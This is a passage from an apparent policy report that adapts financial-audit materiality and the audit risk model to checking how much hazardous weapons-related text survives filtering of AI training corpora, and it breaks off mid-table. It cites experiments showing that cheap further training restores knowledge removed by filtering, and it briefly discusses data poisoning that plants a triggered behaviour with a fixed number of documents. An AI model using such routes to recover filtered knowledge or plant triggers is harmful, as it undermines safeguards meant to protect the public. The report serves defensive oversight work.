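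The Court's worry about trivia applies even where the possible harm is a weapon. Under a stricter test that counted any document that *might* matter as material, an auditor would flag much of the virology literature. But the Court also thought that judges should resolve doubts in favour of the people the law protects, because management controls what the statement contains. A developer likewise controls its corpus, so the same rule for doubtful cases seems right.

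The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting rules, declined to set general numerical standards of materiality. In a passage that the SEC's staff quote, it held that no formula could capture everything that enters into "an experienced human judgment". For hazardous text, there is hardly any experience to draw on. A numerical limit set in advance could also go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites pretraining compute, an early test for which models to regulate, as an example of how such a measure can go wrong.

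Financial auditors treat their materiality limit as provisional. Under both the US and the UK standards, they must revise it if they learn something during the audit that would have led them to choose a different one. That flexibility is risky in a corpus audit, because a developer found to be twenty times over the limit would have a strong incentive to argue that the limit was too strict. A sensible safeguard would be to publish the limit before testing starts and let the auditor lower it during the audit but not raise it.

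### Choosing a base for the limit

The familiar 5% threshold is far too loose here. Five percent of the invented corpus is 50 billion tokens, or about 50 million documents, but only 1 million documents were hazardous before filtering. A developer could therefore pass without ever running a filter, even if the limit were 0.1%.

A percentage of profit works as a materiality threshold because investors value a company partly by its profit, so a 5% error in profit shifts their estimate of the company's value by a similar proportion. The size of a corpus has no such link to harm. A developer with a billion documents could double its allowance of hazardous ones by adding a billion harmless ones. The extra text might make the hazardous documents harder for a model to learn from, but this should be tested by experiment before a threshold relies on it. A limit of 1,000 documents in the original corpus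 would be 0.0001%, and it would be simpler to state the count.

Setting the limit as a percentage of the original hazardous text is little better, because nobody knows the original amount and a developer that started with more could keep more. A 5% limit, which is the same as requiring 95% recall, would let a developer that started with a million hazardous documents keep 50,000. A developer that had scraped dirtier websites and started with 10 million could keep 500,000.

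The table compares four other ways of setting the limit. The figures in it are invented.

| Limit based on | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute count | At most 1,000 hazardous documents | An auditor can estimate it from a sample | Gives a vague summary the same weight as a usable manual |
| Distinct facts | At most 50 hazardous facts | Copies do not use up the allowance | Somebody has to list the facts first |
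| Severity class | None of the worst class found, and at most 1,000 of the next | Puts the strictest limit on the most dangerous text | Experts have to agree on where the classes divide |
| Resulting capability | The model does no better on weapons questions than one that never saw such text | Comes closest to what people fear | Nobody can check it until the model exists |

Setting a separate limit for each severity class seems the most promising approach. It resembles the furniture maker's audit, where the auditor set a separate, lower limit for directors' pay. For biology, the top class could come from the narrow set of most dangerous topics that Marshall and colleagues drew up. The SEC staff's objection to letting errors cancel out would also apply, so finding only 200 documents in the milder class should not justify keeping ten from the worst.

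A limit on capability applies to the claim about what the model knows, so it can't replace a limit on the number of documents, but it could justify one. Researchers could train models on corpora with known amounts of hazardous text, find the amount at which dangerous knowledge appears, and set the document limit well below it. The limit would then be based on harm, unlike the figure of 1,000. The result would hold only for models and training methods like the ones tested, so the limit would need regular revision.

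### When one document is enough

Financial auditors know that size is often a poor guide to importance, though every limit discussed so far relies on it. Under the PCAOB's (2017) standard on evaluating audit results, a small illegal payment could be material if there is a reasonable possibility that it could lead to a material liability or loss of revenue. For example, a company that pays a £500 bribe may lose a government contract worth millions if the bribe is discovered.

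A single complete and usable set of weapons instructions might be material for the same reason, even though at average length it would be 1,000 tokens out of a trillion. It is uncertain how much a model would retain from a document that appears only once. But a reader told that the corpus contained one hazardous document, well within the limit of 1,000 documents, would want to know whether it was a usable set of weapons instructions.

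Several circumstances in the SEC's bulletin have counterparts in a corpus. One is a change in a trend, as when the estimate of surviving documents rises from 200 for one model to 900 for the next. Both figures are under the limit, but the filter is getting worse. Another is intent. The SEC's staff do not think intent makes an error material by itself, but they treat it as evidence of materiality, since managers who falsify a figure presumably expect readers to care about it. If an engineer quietly exempted 100 virology papers from the filter to improve the model's biology scores, the small number would be a poor excuse. The staff also thought investors would object to managers who misstated earnings by just less than the threshold. A developer that loosened its filter until the estimate reached 990 would be doing much the same thing.

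According to the FRC's standard, it is not practicable to design procedures that would detect every misstatement that could be material solely because of its nature. The PCAOB similarly says that doing so "ordinarily is not practical". Auditors are still expected to watch for such misstatements and evaluate any they find.

Financial auditors can tolerate the errors that sampling misses, because most of the errors that matter are either large or in places they already know to be sensitive. In a training corpus, the documents that sampling misses may include the text people fear most. A random sample of 100,000 documents from nearly a billion has about a one in 10,000 chance of including any particular document.

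The standards rule out looking for everything, but auditors could narrow the gap by looking for specific documents named in advance. Experts could draw up a confidential list of known dangerous documents, and a program could search the whole corpus for them, including close copies. A full search is more practical for text than for goods in a warehouse. The FRC suggested in 2017 that materiality may become less important as technology lets auditors examine more of a company's transactions.

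But the surviving documents are the ones the developer's filter missed in a complete search. An auditor's search tool built on similar keywords and training examples would probably miss many of them too. And the experts can't list dangerous documents they have never seen.

This is the most serious flaw in the analogy. A materiality limit might let an auditor say that the filter did not fail on a large scale, but it does not support the claim that no usable document remains. The public could easily take "no material misstatement" to mean that not a single usable document is left.

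### The case for zero

Some readers will think the only acceptable limit is zero. A policy of allowing 1,000 weapons documents would be hard to defend in public. Unlike investors who lose money because of a tolerated error, the victims of an attack never agreed to take a risk. A company may also treat the limit as an allowance and stop improving its filter once the count falls below it.

Financial law gives this view some support. SEC staff point out that US public companies must keep books that are accurate in reasonable detail, even where the errors are immaterial, and that deliberately recording a small falsehood can be illegal. An auditor who discovers an illegal act must tell management even if it has no material effect on the accounts, unless the act is clearly inconsequential.

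Nobody could verify that a filtered corpus contains no hazardous text. An auditor who read 100,000 random documents from the corpus and found nothing hazardous could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 30,000 hazardous documents remained. Even reading every document would not prove there were none, because readers overlook things and disagree about borderline cases. A developer could get closer to zero with a stricter filter, but that would also remove more ordinary biology and medicine. It could also report a lower count by narrowing the definition of "hazardous" or searching less thoroughly, and a rule that penalized every discovery would encourage both.

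A limit of zero does make sense for documents that somebody has found. According to the FRC's 2017 review, auditors in an ordinary audit must ask management to correct every misstatement they find unless it is clearly trivial, even if the total is far below the materiality level. A corpus auditor could likewise insist that the developer delete every hazardous document that anyone identifies, and apply the limit only to the estimated number still unidentified. A promise that no document on the experts' list remains would also set the limit at zero, and a program could check it, at least for exact and close copies.

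The cost of correction also matters. The SEC's staff think a company is unlikely to be acting reasonably if it leaves an error in its books that it could fix with little cost or delay. Deleting a document from a corpus costs almost nothing before training, but afterwards the developer would have to retrain the model or try to remove what it had learned. An auditor can therefore hold the developer to a much stricter standard before training than after it.

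The hypothetical developer could not get under the limit just by deleting the documents the auditor finds, because removing the two found in the earlier sample would still leave a projected 19,998. To get down to 1,000, the developer would have to improve the filter enough to catch 95% of the documents it missed.

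## How surviving text affects what a model knows

Replacing the invented limit of 1,000 documents with a justified one would require showing how much a model learns from 100, 1,000 and 20,000 surviving documents. Toxicologists call such a relation a dose-response curve. They give animals different amounts of a chemical, record the harm at each dose, and set a limit well below the lowest harmful dose. For a corpus, the dose is the amount of hazardous text that survives filtering, and the response is what the trained model can do with it.

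Most experiments on filtering compare models trained on all of the hazardous text with models trained on almost none of it. They show that filtering works, but they reveal little about the effect of amounts in between, where a limit on surviving text would fall.

### Models with almost all of the text removed

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Every model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns. One model trained on unfiltered text. For the others, the researchers filtered the text in each training phase with either the blocklist alone, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or the blocklist and the classifier, which removed fewer. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once to keep the total number of tokens the same for all models.

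The researchers measured proxy knowledge with four-option questions on biology related to weapons, after dropping questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. Guessing scores 25% on either version.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Proxy knowledge, options shown | Proxy knowledge, options hidden | General ability |
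|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

All four filters substantially lowered proxy knowledge and left general ability about the same. The differences among them were small and inconsistent, and the filter with the best result when the model saw the answer options had the worst result when it didn't. The models scored at chance with the options hidden but about ten points above chance with them shown, so whether they ended up ignorant also depends on the test.

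The most useful model for a dose-response curve would be one trained with a much looser filter. O'Brien and colleagues built one, which they call "extra weak". Its filter removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents, so it probably left more proxy material behind. But their table of scores has no row for this model, and they left it out of their main experiments. They released it, so others could test it without training their own.

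The researchers also trained the filtered models on papers about biological threats, to try to teach them the hazardous material they had missed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 305 million tokens, which was over ten times better than models whose hazardous knowledge the researchers had tried to suppress after training. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text did not teach the filtered models this material either, although it quickly undid the suppression in the other models.

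This result doesn't establish a safe limit for surviving text, even though the 20,000 surviving documents in the invented corpus contain about 20 million tokens, a fifteenth of the 305 million that the filtered models resisted. Those 305 million tokens came from research papers chosen as harmless stand-ins, and a set of surviving documents could include something far more useful to an attacker. Models may also learn differently from text concentrated at the end of training than from text scattered through a trillion tokens.

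### Larger models

A limit based on small models would be of little use if larger ones responded differently. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on data filtered to try to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They then estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. To match the largest filtered model, it would need about 1/30 of the computation when whole documents had been removed, and less than 1/7,000 when individual tokens had been removed. Both reductions were greater for larger models.

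In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics along with code in Lisp, a rare programming language. They suspect that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models also learn things specific to each subject, which a filtered model can't learn elsewhere. The trend rests on a single training run at each of the two largest sizes.

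The most recent evidence comes from models trained on protein sequences instead of prose. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, and the effect was again greater in larger models. It barely affected their performance on other proteins.

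These results are encouraging for filtering, but they describe the gap between filtered and unfiltered models. A regulator would care more about the filtered model's absolute ability, which can rise even as the gap widens. Maiwald and colleagues scored how well their models ranked the effects of mutations in viral proteins, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. From the smallest model to the largest, the score rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. Because the filtered models still improved with size, a large one could exceed a capability limit that a small one stays well within.

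The protein experiments also show that the amount of data removed is a poor guide to the effect. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest (4.8% of the data instead of 0.11%), but it increased prediction error on viral proteins by only about 1.6 times as much. The narrowest filter, which targeted viruses that infect humans, caused most of the damage to performance. For text, this favours setting the strictest limit on the most dangerous class.

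Further training can undo the effect of filtering. Maiwald and colleagues restored nearly all of the lost performance by training the filtered models on the removed sequences, which took less than $80 of computing time even at 3 billion parameters. They estimate that undoing O'Brien and colleagues' text filtering would cost less than $100. Both figures assume the attacker already has suitable data. Viral sequences are mostly public, but O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be the bottleneck for an attacker working with text, since the dataset they used and its test questions cost over $200,000 to make.

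Even training on harmless data restored part of the ability. When Maiwald and colleagues trained their largest filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap with the original unfiltered model. A limit on hazardous documents cannot prevent this, because such measurements are not hazardous.

### Filters that miss some of the text

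Researchers have known for years that models can learn from small amounts of text. In 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 was found to have learned some basic French, although it had trained on English documents with only occasional French phrases in them. More recent experiments have tried to measure the effect of such small amounts, and they come closer to providing the evidence needed to set a limit on how much hazardous text can remain in training data.

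Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (*Beyond Data Filtering*, 2025) directly varied how much text survived filtering. They trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, treated Spanish as the knowledge to remove, and let a chosen share of the Spanish stories through the filter. The models' predictions of Spanish improved quickly when even a little Spanish got through. A filter that missed 1% of the Spanish, or about 7 million tokens, did visibly worse than a perfect one. The imperfect filter's 99% recall is higher than the 98% in the invented example.

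Roland and colleagues tested a much worse filter. They hid the subject labels on half of the training data for a model with 400 million parameters, so half of the restricted text stayed in. The model still predicted restricted text as well as an unfiltered model would after 85% of its training. Part of that ability is general skill with language, which no filter would remove. In a smaller experiment with children's stories, even models trained with a complete filter reached 78% on the same measure.

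Rathi and Radford got a similar result by flipping their classifier's labels at random. A small increase in the error rate did the most harm when the classifier was accurate, and further increases mattered less. The flips also removed harmless text, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the surviving text.

All three experiments suggest a curve that rises steeply at first and then flattens. If hazardous text behaves this way, the first few surviving documents matter most, so cutting 500,000 documents to 250,000 would achieve little. The developer would gain most from the last improvements to its filter.

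The curve also depends on the training method. Shilov and colleagues tested a technique that confines what the model learns from labelled hazardous text to a small set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training. What the model learns from unlabelled hazardous text tends to end up in the same parameters. In one run the labels missed 144 million tokens of Spanish, but after the deletion the model was only as good at Spanish as one trained ordinarily on 965,000 tokens of it. In a separate test on Wikipedia, the technique slowed general learning by about 6%. If it works at larger scales, two developers with identical surviving text could end up with very different models, and a single document limit would be too strict for one or too loose for the other.

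### How often a model has to see a fact

Experiments on individual facts suggest a very different curve. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) found that a model trained only on short biographies stores an amount of knowledge proportional to its size. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the biographies are only a small part of the training data, as specialised knowledge usually is. They invented hundreds of thousands of people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer, and mixed their biographies into ordinary web text.

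When biographies made up less than a certain share of the training text, the models learned almost none of the facts in them. A model with 410 million parameters recalled close to none of the facts at a share of 30%, and about 80% of them at 40%. Longer training barely helped below the threshold. A model with 70 million parameters still recalled almost nothing at a share of 20%, even after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

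Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing a model to somebody packing a bag of limited size. The model reduces its overall prediction error most by using its limited capacity to store whatever is most useful for predicting its training text. It therefore doesn't store a rare fact until the fact becomes common enough or the model becomes large enough. The frequency a fact needs to reach falls as models get larger, in a regular way that researchers can in principle predict.

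At a 20% share, each biography made up about one part in 1.6 million of the training text. An average document in the invented corpus makes up one part in a billion, about 600 times less. A model might therefore not learn from a hazardous document that appears only once, but the model tested had 70 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and nobody has shown that the pattern holds for the largest models.

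An auditor should report the number of copies as well as the number of distinct documents, because a model may learn something from a thousand copies of a hazardous document that it would not learn from one. Gu and colleagues found that their models learned more facts when the training data included fewer biographies, because each one then appeared more often.

One likely reason the two kinds of experiment disagree is that Spanish and medicine have a structure that carries over from one text to the next, so a little exposure helps with the rest of the subject. Learning one invented person's birth date doesn't help a model predict anyone else's. Hazardous knowledge probably includes both kinds of information. A model can piece together general laboratory technique from many sources, but an arbitrary detail, such as a particular temperature, has to come from a specific source. The two kinds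 could follow different curves, and a single limit would have to be low enough for both.

Research from 2025 that Shilov and colleagues cite found that a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents can change the behaviour of models of different sizes. This does not settle whether the limit on hazardous text should be a small absolute number, because planting a behaviour is easier than teaching a subject. An attacker writes poisoned documents to teach one simple response, such as producing nonsense after an unusual phrase, and nothing else in the corpus contradicts them. Documents that survive a filter by accident have no common purpose. They cover different topics, disagree with one another and leave out steps, and a model has to combine them with other knowledge before they are useful. The poisoning result still counts against limits set as a percentage, because the poisoned share can shrink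 towards zero as the corpus grows while the effect remains.

### Text that arrives late in training

Developers often save their highest-quality data for the end of training. In the annealing phase O'Brien and colleagues used, about 30% of the tokens came from academic papers and reference works. They chose this mixture partly to raise the unfiltered model's score on proxy knowledge, so that filtering would have some knowledge to remove.

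A surviving document makes up a larger share of the text in a final training phase than in the whole corpus. In a final phase of 50 billion tokens, 1,000 average documents would make up 0.002% of the text, which is 20 times their share of the whole hypothetical corpus.

There is little evidence on whether a model learns more from each document when the document appears late in training. O'Brien and colleagues tried a stricter filter early and a looser one late, then the reverse, and found that the order made no consistent difference to proxy knowledge. Roland and colleagues compared models trained on the specialised text throughout with models trained on it only in a separate final phase, and found small differences. Until this is tested properly, it seems sensible to apply the limit to exposures instead of files, so that a document used four times in training counts four times. An auditor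 should also estimate the surviving text in the final phase separately.

### Deriving a limit from a curve

If researchers had a good curve, they could derive a limit by choosing the highest tolerable capability, finding the number of documents at which a model reaches it, and subtracting a margin for uncertainty.

The following numbers are invented. Researchers train models of the same size on copies of a corpus that differ only in how many hazardous documents were left in. They train three models on each copy, then give each model a four-option test on which guessing scores 25%.

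| Surviving documents | Average score | Cautious upper estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 27% |
| 100 | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| 1,000 | 27% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 34% | 36% |
| 100,000 | 45% | 47% |

A regulator might decide that a score of 30% is tolerable. The average score passes 30% between 1,000 and 10,000 documents. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of the document count, it reaches 30% at about 2,700 documents. But the three models at each document count scored differently, and another model might score above the average, so a more cautious estimate is about 1,400.

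The developer plans to release a larger model than the ones in the experiment, so the regulator halves the figure to 700 documents to allow for errors in the curve, and makes that the materiality limit. The auditor then sets a working limit of 70% of the materiality limit, or 490 documents, to allow for hazardous text that the audit fails to find. A more careful audit would miss less of this text, which would justify raising the working limit but not the materiality limit.

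This works tolerably well because the invented curve is smooth. Suppose instead that the score stays at 25% up to 10,000 documents and is 45% at 100,000, with a sudden jump somewhere between, as in the biography experiments. Since the experiment doesn't show where the jump is, the only defensible starting point is 10,000, the highest dose that did no harm. The margin has to be large because a small error could mean the difference between no knowledge and a great deal. If the curve rises steeply from the first documents, the score might reach 30% at a dose too small for any auditor to measure. The regulator would then have to accept a higher score or rely on safeguards other than filtering.

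### Why nobody can draw the curve yet

The vertical axis is the hardest part because every experiment described here measured a stand-in for risk, such as multiple-choice answers about virology or the ability to predict Spanish. Choosing a tolerable score requires knowing how it relates to an attacker's chances, and Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet links their measures to biological risk. A rule can easily set a limit of 30% on a multiple-choice test, but nobody can say how many more people could build a weapon with a model that scores 35%.

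A curve measured at one model size may also be wrong for another. So far, filtering has generally worked better as models grow, but Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. Gu and colleagues found that a small model's performance can be almost useless for predicting a larger one's. If the small model is below its threshold and the large one is above, a harmful dose would look harmless in an experiment on the small model. The largest language models in these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters. The factor of two in the invented example was a guess, and no published result supports a better one.

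Very few experiments vary the surviving text itself, and those that do use far too much of it. The surviving text in the experiments by Shilov and colleagues and by Roland and colleagues was thousands of times more concentrated than 1,000 documents would be in the invented corpus. Sensibly, neither team used text that was actually dangerous.

Cost is only part of the explanation. A full training run by O'Brien and colleagues took about 15,600 hours of processor time. Testing five doses with three models each would take fifteen such runs, or about $940,000 at the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume. That is a lot for a university but very little for a leading AI company. A cheaper version could start from one of the pre-annealing filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues released, and add known amounts of proxy text only in the final phase. This would take about an eleventh of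 the computation, or roughly $85,000, but would measure only the effect of late exposure. Either experiment would provide a measurement where there is now only a guess, though neither would settle what happens in the largest models.

Even a perfect curve would cover only what a model learns in training. Filtered models can still use information that a user supplies, as O'Brien and colleagues found when they gave their models scientific abstracts. A safeguard added after training, which disrupts a model's processing of hazardous topics, stopped models from using the abstracts. But that safeguard, like every other defence they tried, failed when the researchers both supplied the abstracts and trained the models further on hazardous text.

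O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document to give a model can also read it without the model's help. That is true of a short, clear answer in an abstract. It is less reassuring for a long technical paper that the person can't follow but a capable model can explain. Limiting the text that survives in training data would not reduce that help.

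## The audit risk model applied to a filtered corpus

Whatever limit a regulator chose, an auditor would still have to decide how hard to search for surviving text. Financial auditors plan their testing with the audit risk model, which they usually write as a product:

Audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Each term is a probability. An auditor gives a clean opinion on a materially wrong claim only if the claim was open to material error, the company's controls failed to correct the error, and the auditor's tests then missed it. The PCAOB's standard on audit risk describes audit risk only as "a function of" the other risks, and the formula that multiplies them comes from an appendix to *AS 2315*, its standard on audit sampling.

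### Solving for detection risk

The auditor starts by choosing a tolerable audit risk. The appendix uses 5% as an illustration. Leslie (1984), in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*, remarked that the same figure in an earlier American standard seemed to have become a standard in its own right. The auditor then assesses inherent risk and control risk, and solves for the only factor that the audit itself can change:

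Detection risk = audit risk ÷ (inherent risk × control risk)

If the auditor puts inherent risk and control risk at 100%, detection risk can be no higher than 5%. If the auditor has good evidence that control risk is only 20%, detection risk can rise to 0.05 ÷ (1 × 0.2), or 25%. If the auditor expects to find no errors in a random sample, this change cuts the required sample size by more than half. An auditor who overestimates how well a filter works will therefore read too few documents.

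The appendix splits detection risk between the two forms of substantive testing. One part is the risk that analytical procedures (the analysis of patterns) miss a material error, and the other is the risk that a test of details (the examination of items) also misses it. In a corpus, an analytical procedure might compare the share of documents that the filter removed from each batch, since a batch that lost almost nothing may have skipped the filter. The test of details would be reading documents. In one of the PCAOB's examples, inherent risk is 100%, control risk is 50%, and analytical procedures have a 30% chance of missing a material error. To keep audit risk at 5%, the test of details can then have a risk of 0.05 ÷ (1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or 33%.

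If the other three factors multiply to less than 5%, the auditor may not need a test of details. An auditor of a corpus could then sign an opinion without reading any of the text, so a mistake in those factors would matter a great deal. The PCAOB cautions that the model is "not intended to be a mathematical formula" covering every factor.

### What the three risks mean for a corpus

Suppose the developer of the invented corpus claims that no more than 1,000 hazardous documents remain. Inherent risk is the chance that this claim would be materially wrong if the developer had no filter. Because the raw text contains a million hazardous documents, the inherent risk is 100%. It would probably be close to 100% for any large web corpus, because 1,000 documents in a corpus of a billion is only one in a million.

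Control risk is the chance that the filter and the procedures around it leave more than 1,000. Those procedures include making sure every batch goes through the filter, restricting who can change its threshold, and checking text that arrives after filtering. The PCAOB's *AS 2110* lists similar risks in accounting software, such as unauthorised changes to programs, and requires auditors to consider whether managers might override the controls.

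Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own search fails to reveal that more than 1,000 remain.

Some safeguards, such as refusing to collect text from certain websites, reduce the amount of hazardous text before the filter runs. Leslie called such controls preventive and assessed them together with inherent risk. A filter, by contrast, is a detective control, which catches errors that have already occurred. He also argued that weak controls do not imply high inherent risk. A bank that left its securities on office tables would soon lose them, but a company that makes two-ton concrete supports has little need for a fence. Similarly, unfiltered children's stories would add very little risk of exceeding the limit.

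### Inherent risk by data source

Auditors rarely assess a whole company at once, because parts of the same account can carry very different risks. The natural way to divide a corpus is by the source of its text. The numbers in this table are invented, but they add up to the totals for the corpus used throughout this report.

| Source | Documents | Hazardous before filtering | Recall | Hazardous after filtering |
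|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web crawl | 900 million | 600,000 | 98.5% | 9,000 |
| Scientific papers | 20 million | 300,000 | 99% | 3,000 |
| Code | 50 million | 10,000 | 80% | 2,000 |
| Machine-generated text | 25 million | 60,000 | 91% | 5,400 |
| Late-stage curated data | 5 million | 30,000 | 98% | 600 |
| Total | 1 billion | 1 million | 98% | 20,000 |

The web crawl has a low rate of hazardous text but so many documents that it contributes the most hazardous text overall. Scientific papers have the highest rate. However, a filter may work unusually well on them if its developers took the keywords from papers, as O'Brien and colleagues did. Code contains little hazardous text, but a filter built for prose might miss it in a program's comments.

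Machine-generated text deserves more suspicion than its size alone would justify. Developers often use one model to rewrite existing documents as training data for another. A rewrite can keep a dangerous method but drop the technical terms on a blocklist, and one hazardous document can become dozens of versions. In the table, machine-generated text accounts for 6% of the hazardous documents before filtering and 27% of those that remain afterward. The late-stage data has the fewest remaining hazardous documents, but the developer may train the model on each one several times.

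There is little published evidence for ranking real sources this way. The blocklist that O'Brien and colleagues used flagged a slightly larger share of the annealing documents (9.36%) than of the pretraining documents (8.42%). But about half of what it flagged in tests was harmless, so these figures are a poor measure of hazard.

Smaller divisions may not help much. *Beyond the pale* (2026) searched a sample of 200,000 documents from Dolma, an open training corpus, for extremist text and traced that text to the websites it came from. Most of the openly extremist sites supplied only one document each, and more of the text came from message-board comments and informational sites than from openly extremist sites. One notorious forum supplied five documents, so blocking known bad sites would remove some extremist text. But an auditor who searched only sites with bad reputations would miss most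 of it, and the same could be true of weapons-relevant text.

Controls also vary by source. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how a developer divided web pages into mathematics, code, science and technology, English, and other languages. Science and English pages had to reach a threshold on a quality score, code pages were filtered by more complicated rules, and mathematics pages had no classifier. Common rules for cleaning web text would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in the three technical categories. These rules filter for quality, not weapons content, but they show that a tool built for ordinary prose can badly misclassify technical text. A single recall figure for a whole corpus could hide such differences.

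An auditor who assesses each source separately can't give each one a limit of 1,000, since five sources with 900 hazardous documents each would all be within the limit but total 4,500. The PCAOB likewise expects auditors to use a lower limit when they sample only part of an account.

### Why missing 2% is not a control risk of 2%

A developer might argue that control risk is 2% because its filter misses 2% of hazardous documents. Even with inherent risk at 100%, the product of the two would be 2%, below the 5% target, so the auditor could skip the reading and sign.

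This argument is wrong because control risk is the chance that too many hazardous documents survive, not the share that survive. In the PCAOB's appendix, control risk is 50% if the controls would catch a material error about half the time. Here, a material error is a total above the limit. In the invented corpus, 2% of the hazardous documents survive, which is 20,000 documents, or twenty times the limit. If each hazardous document had an independent 2% chance of surviving, the total would nearly always be within about 400 of 20,000. Control risk is therefore almost exactly 100%, and the auditor has to bring detection risk down to 5%.

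The developer would exceed the limit if recall fell even slightly below the required 99.9%. A control risk of 20% would require an 80% chance that recall was at least 99.9%. Showing that a filter catches 98% of test documents is far from enough to establish this.

The same confusion can affect inherent risk. One document in a thousand was hazardous before filtering, so somebody might put inherent risk at 0.1%. Multiplying that by the 2% miss rate gives 0.002%, which is the share of the original corpus made up of hazardous documents that the filter missed. It does not measure the chance of a wrong opinion.

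The filter has to catch nearly everything, but the auditor only has to find enough hazardous text to show that too much remains. The auditor's search can therefore miss far more than 2% and still have a low detection risk. If it catches only a tenth of the 20,000 surviving documents, it finds 2,000, which is enough to disprove the claim.

### The same filter on different corpora

Critics of the audit risk model often object that its factors are not independent. The Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 1* (2000) describes two firms with identical controls, one of them inherently riskier. The same controls are more likely to let a material error through at the riskier firm, so an auditor who looks only at the controls will underestimate that firm's control risk. Filters have the same problem, as these invented figures show.

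| Hazardous documents before filtering | Survivors at 98% recall | Recall needed to leave 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 90% |
| 50,000 | 1,000 | 98% |
| 1 million | 20,000 | 99.9% |
| 10 million | 200,000 | 99.99% |

A filter with 98% recall easily meets the limit on the cleanest corpus but misses it by a wide margin on the dirtiest. An auditor therefore can't assess control risk from recall alone, even if the developer measured it carefully.

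Experienced auditors seem to understand this dependence. In *The Audit Risk Model*, Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler (2000) found that auditors assessing the component risks took their earlier assessments into account when making later ones. In *Research Summary 2*, Messier and Austen (2000) gave eight cases to 124 senior auditors and managers, whose ratings of inherent risk and control risk tended to rise together. These findings partly support using the model, since people can use it sensibly even if it looks like a product of independent numbers. But the auditors in these studies were judging companies, which they had years of practice doing.

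### When the auditor shares the filter's blind spots

Detection risk can also depend on control risk, and for a corpus this is probably the more dangerous connection. Suppose the auditor of the invented corpus builds a classifier that also has 98% recall on a general set of hazardous documents, and runs it on everything the developer's filter let through. If the two tools make unrelated mistakes, the auditor's classifier catches 98% of the 20,000 remaining hazardous documents. If both tools learned from similar papers and keywords, it may catch hardly any. The auditor's classifier has the same 98% recall on the original million hazardous documents in every row of this table.

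| Share of survivors that the auditor's classifier also misses | Survivors found | Survivors not found |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (unrelated mistakes) | 19,600 | 400 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 90% | 2,000 | 18,000 |
| 96% | 800 | 19,200 |
| 100% | 0 | 20,000 |

If the classifier actually misses 50% or even 90% of the hazardous documents left in the corpus, the auditor still finds enough to reject the developer's claim. If it misses 96%, the auditor finds 800, adjusts for the classifier's supposed 2% miss rate, and estimates a total of about 816. That is below the limit of 1,000, so the developer passes with 20,000 hazardous documents in its corpus.

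Audit risk can be much higher than the auditor calculates if the filter and the auditor's search tend to miss the same text. Suppose the auditor puts control risk at 20% and detection risk at 25%, for an audit risk of 5%. But the filter usually fails on slang or unfamiliar languages, which the search also tends to miss. If the search misses the problem 80% of the time when the filter has failed, the real audit risk is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%.

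One fair defence of the formula is that the auditor used the wrong number. The PCAOB's appendix defines the risk for each test on the assumption that a material error exists and that the earlier checks have missed it. If the auditor had used 80%, the formula would have given the correct 16%. But the auditor would then need to measure how well the search finds documents that the filter missed, which is difficult because a general test set contains mostly documents that the filter would catch.

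Searching more text with the same classifier would not help, because this is nonsampling risk. The appendix assumes such risk is negligible, on the grounds that audit firms have good quality controls. But the careful supervision that might stop a junior auditor from misreading an invoice won't make a classifier recognise slang absent from its training data. Human experts who read a random sample without either tool's help would avoid this particular problem, at a much higher cost per document.

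### What a clean result would mean

Audit risk is the probability, assessed before the audit, that the claim is materially wrong and the auditor misses it. It can be very different from the probability that the claim is materially wrong given that the auditor found nothing, which is what a reader of a clean opinion wants to know.

Leslie illustrated this criticism with an example in which the controls and tests together had a 3% chance of missing a material error. If inherent risk is 75%, multiplying it by that 3% gives 2.25%, but the chance of a material error after a clean result is 8.26%. Raising inherent risk to 98% increases the product only to 2.94%, but it increases the chance of a material error after a clean result to 59.51%. If the auditor already knows that a material error exists, a clean result shows only that the audit failed to find it.

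For a corpus, let *p* be the chance that too much text survived the filter, which is inherent risk multiplied by control risk, and let *d* be detection risk. If the audit always passes a corpus that is within the limit, then:

Chance that a clean opinion is wrong = *pd* ÷ (*pd* + 1 − *p*)

| Chance that too much survived (*p*) | Detection risk for a 5% target (*d*) | Chance that a clean opinion is wrong |
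|---|---|---|
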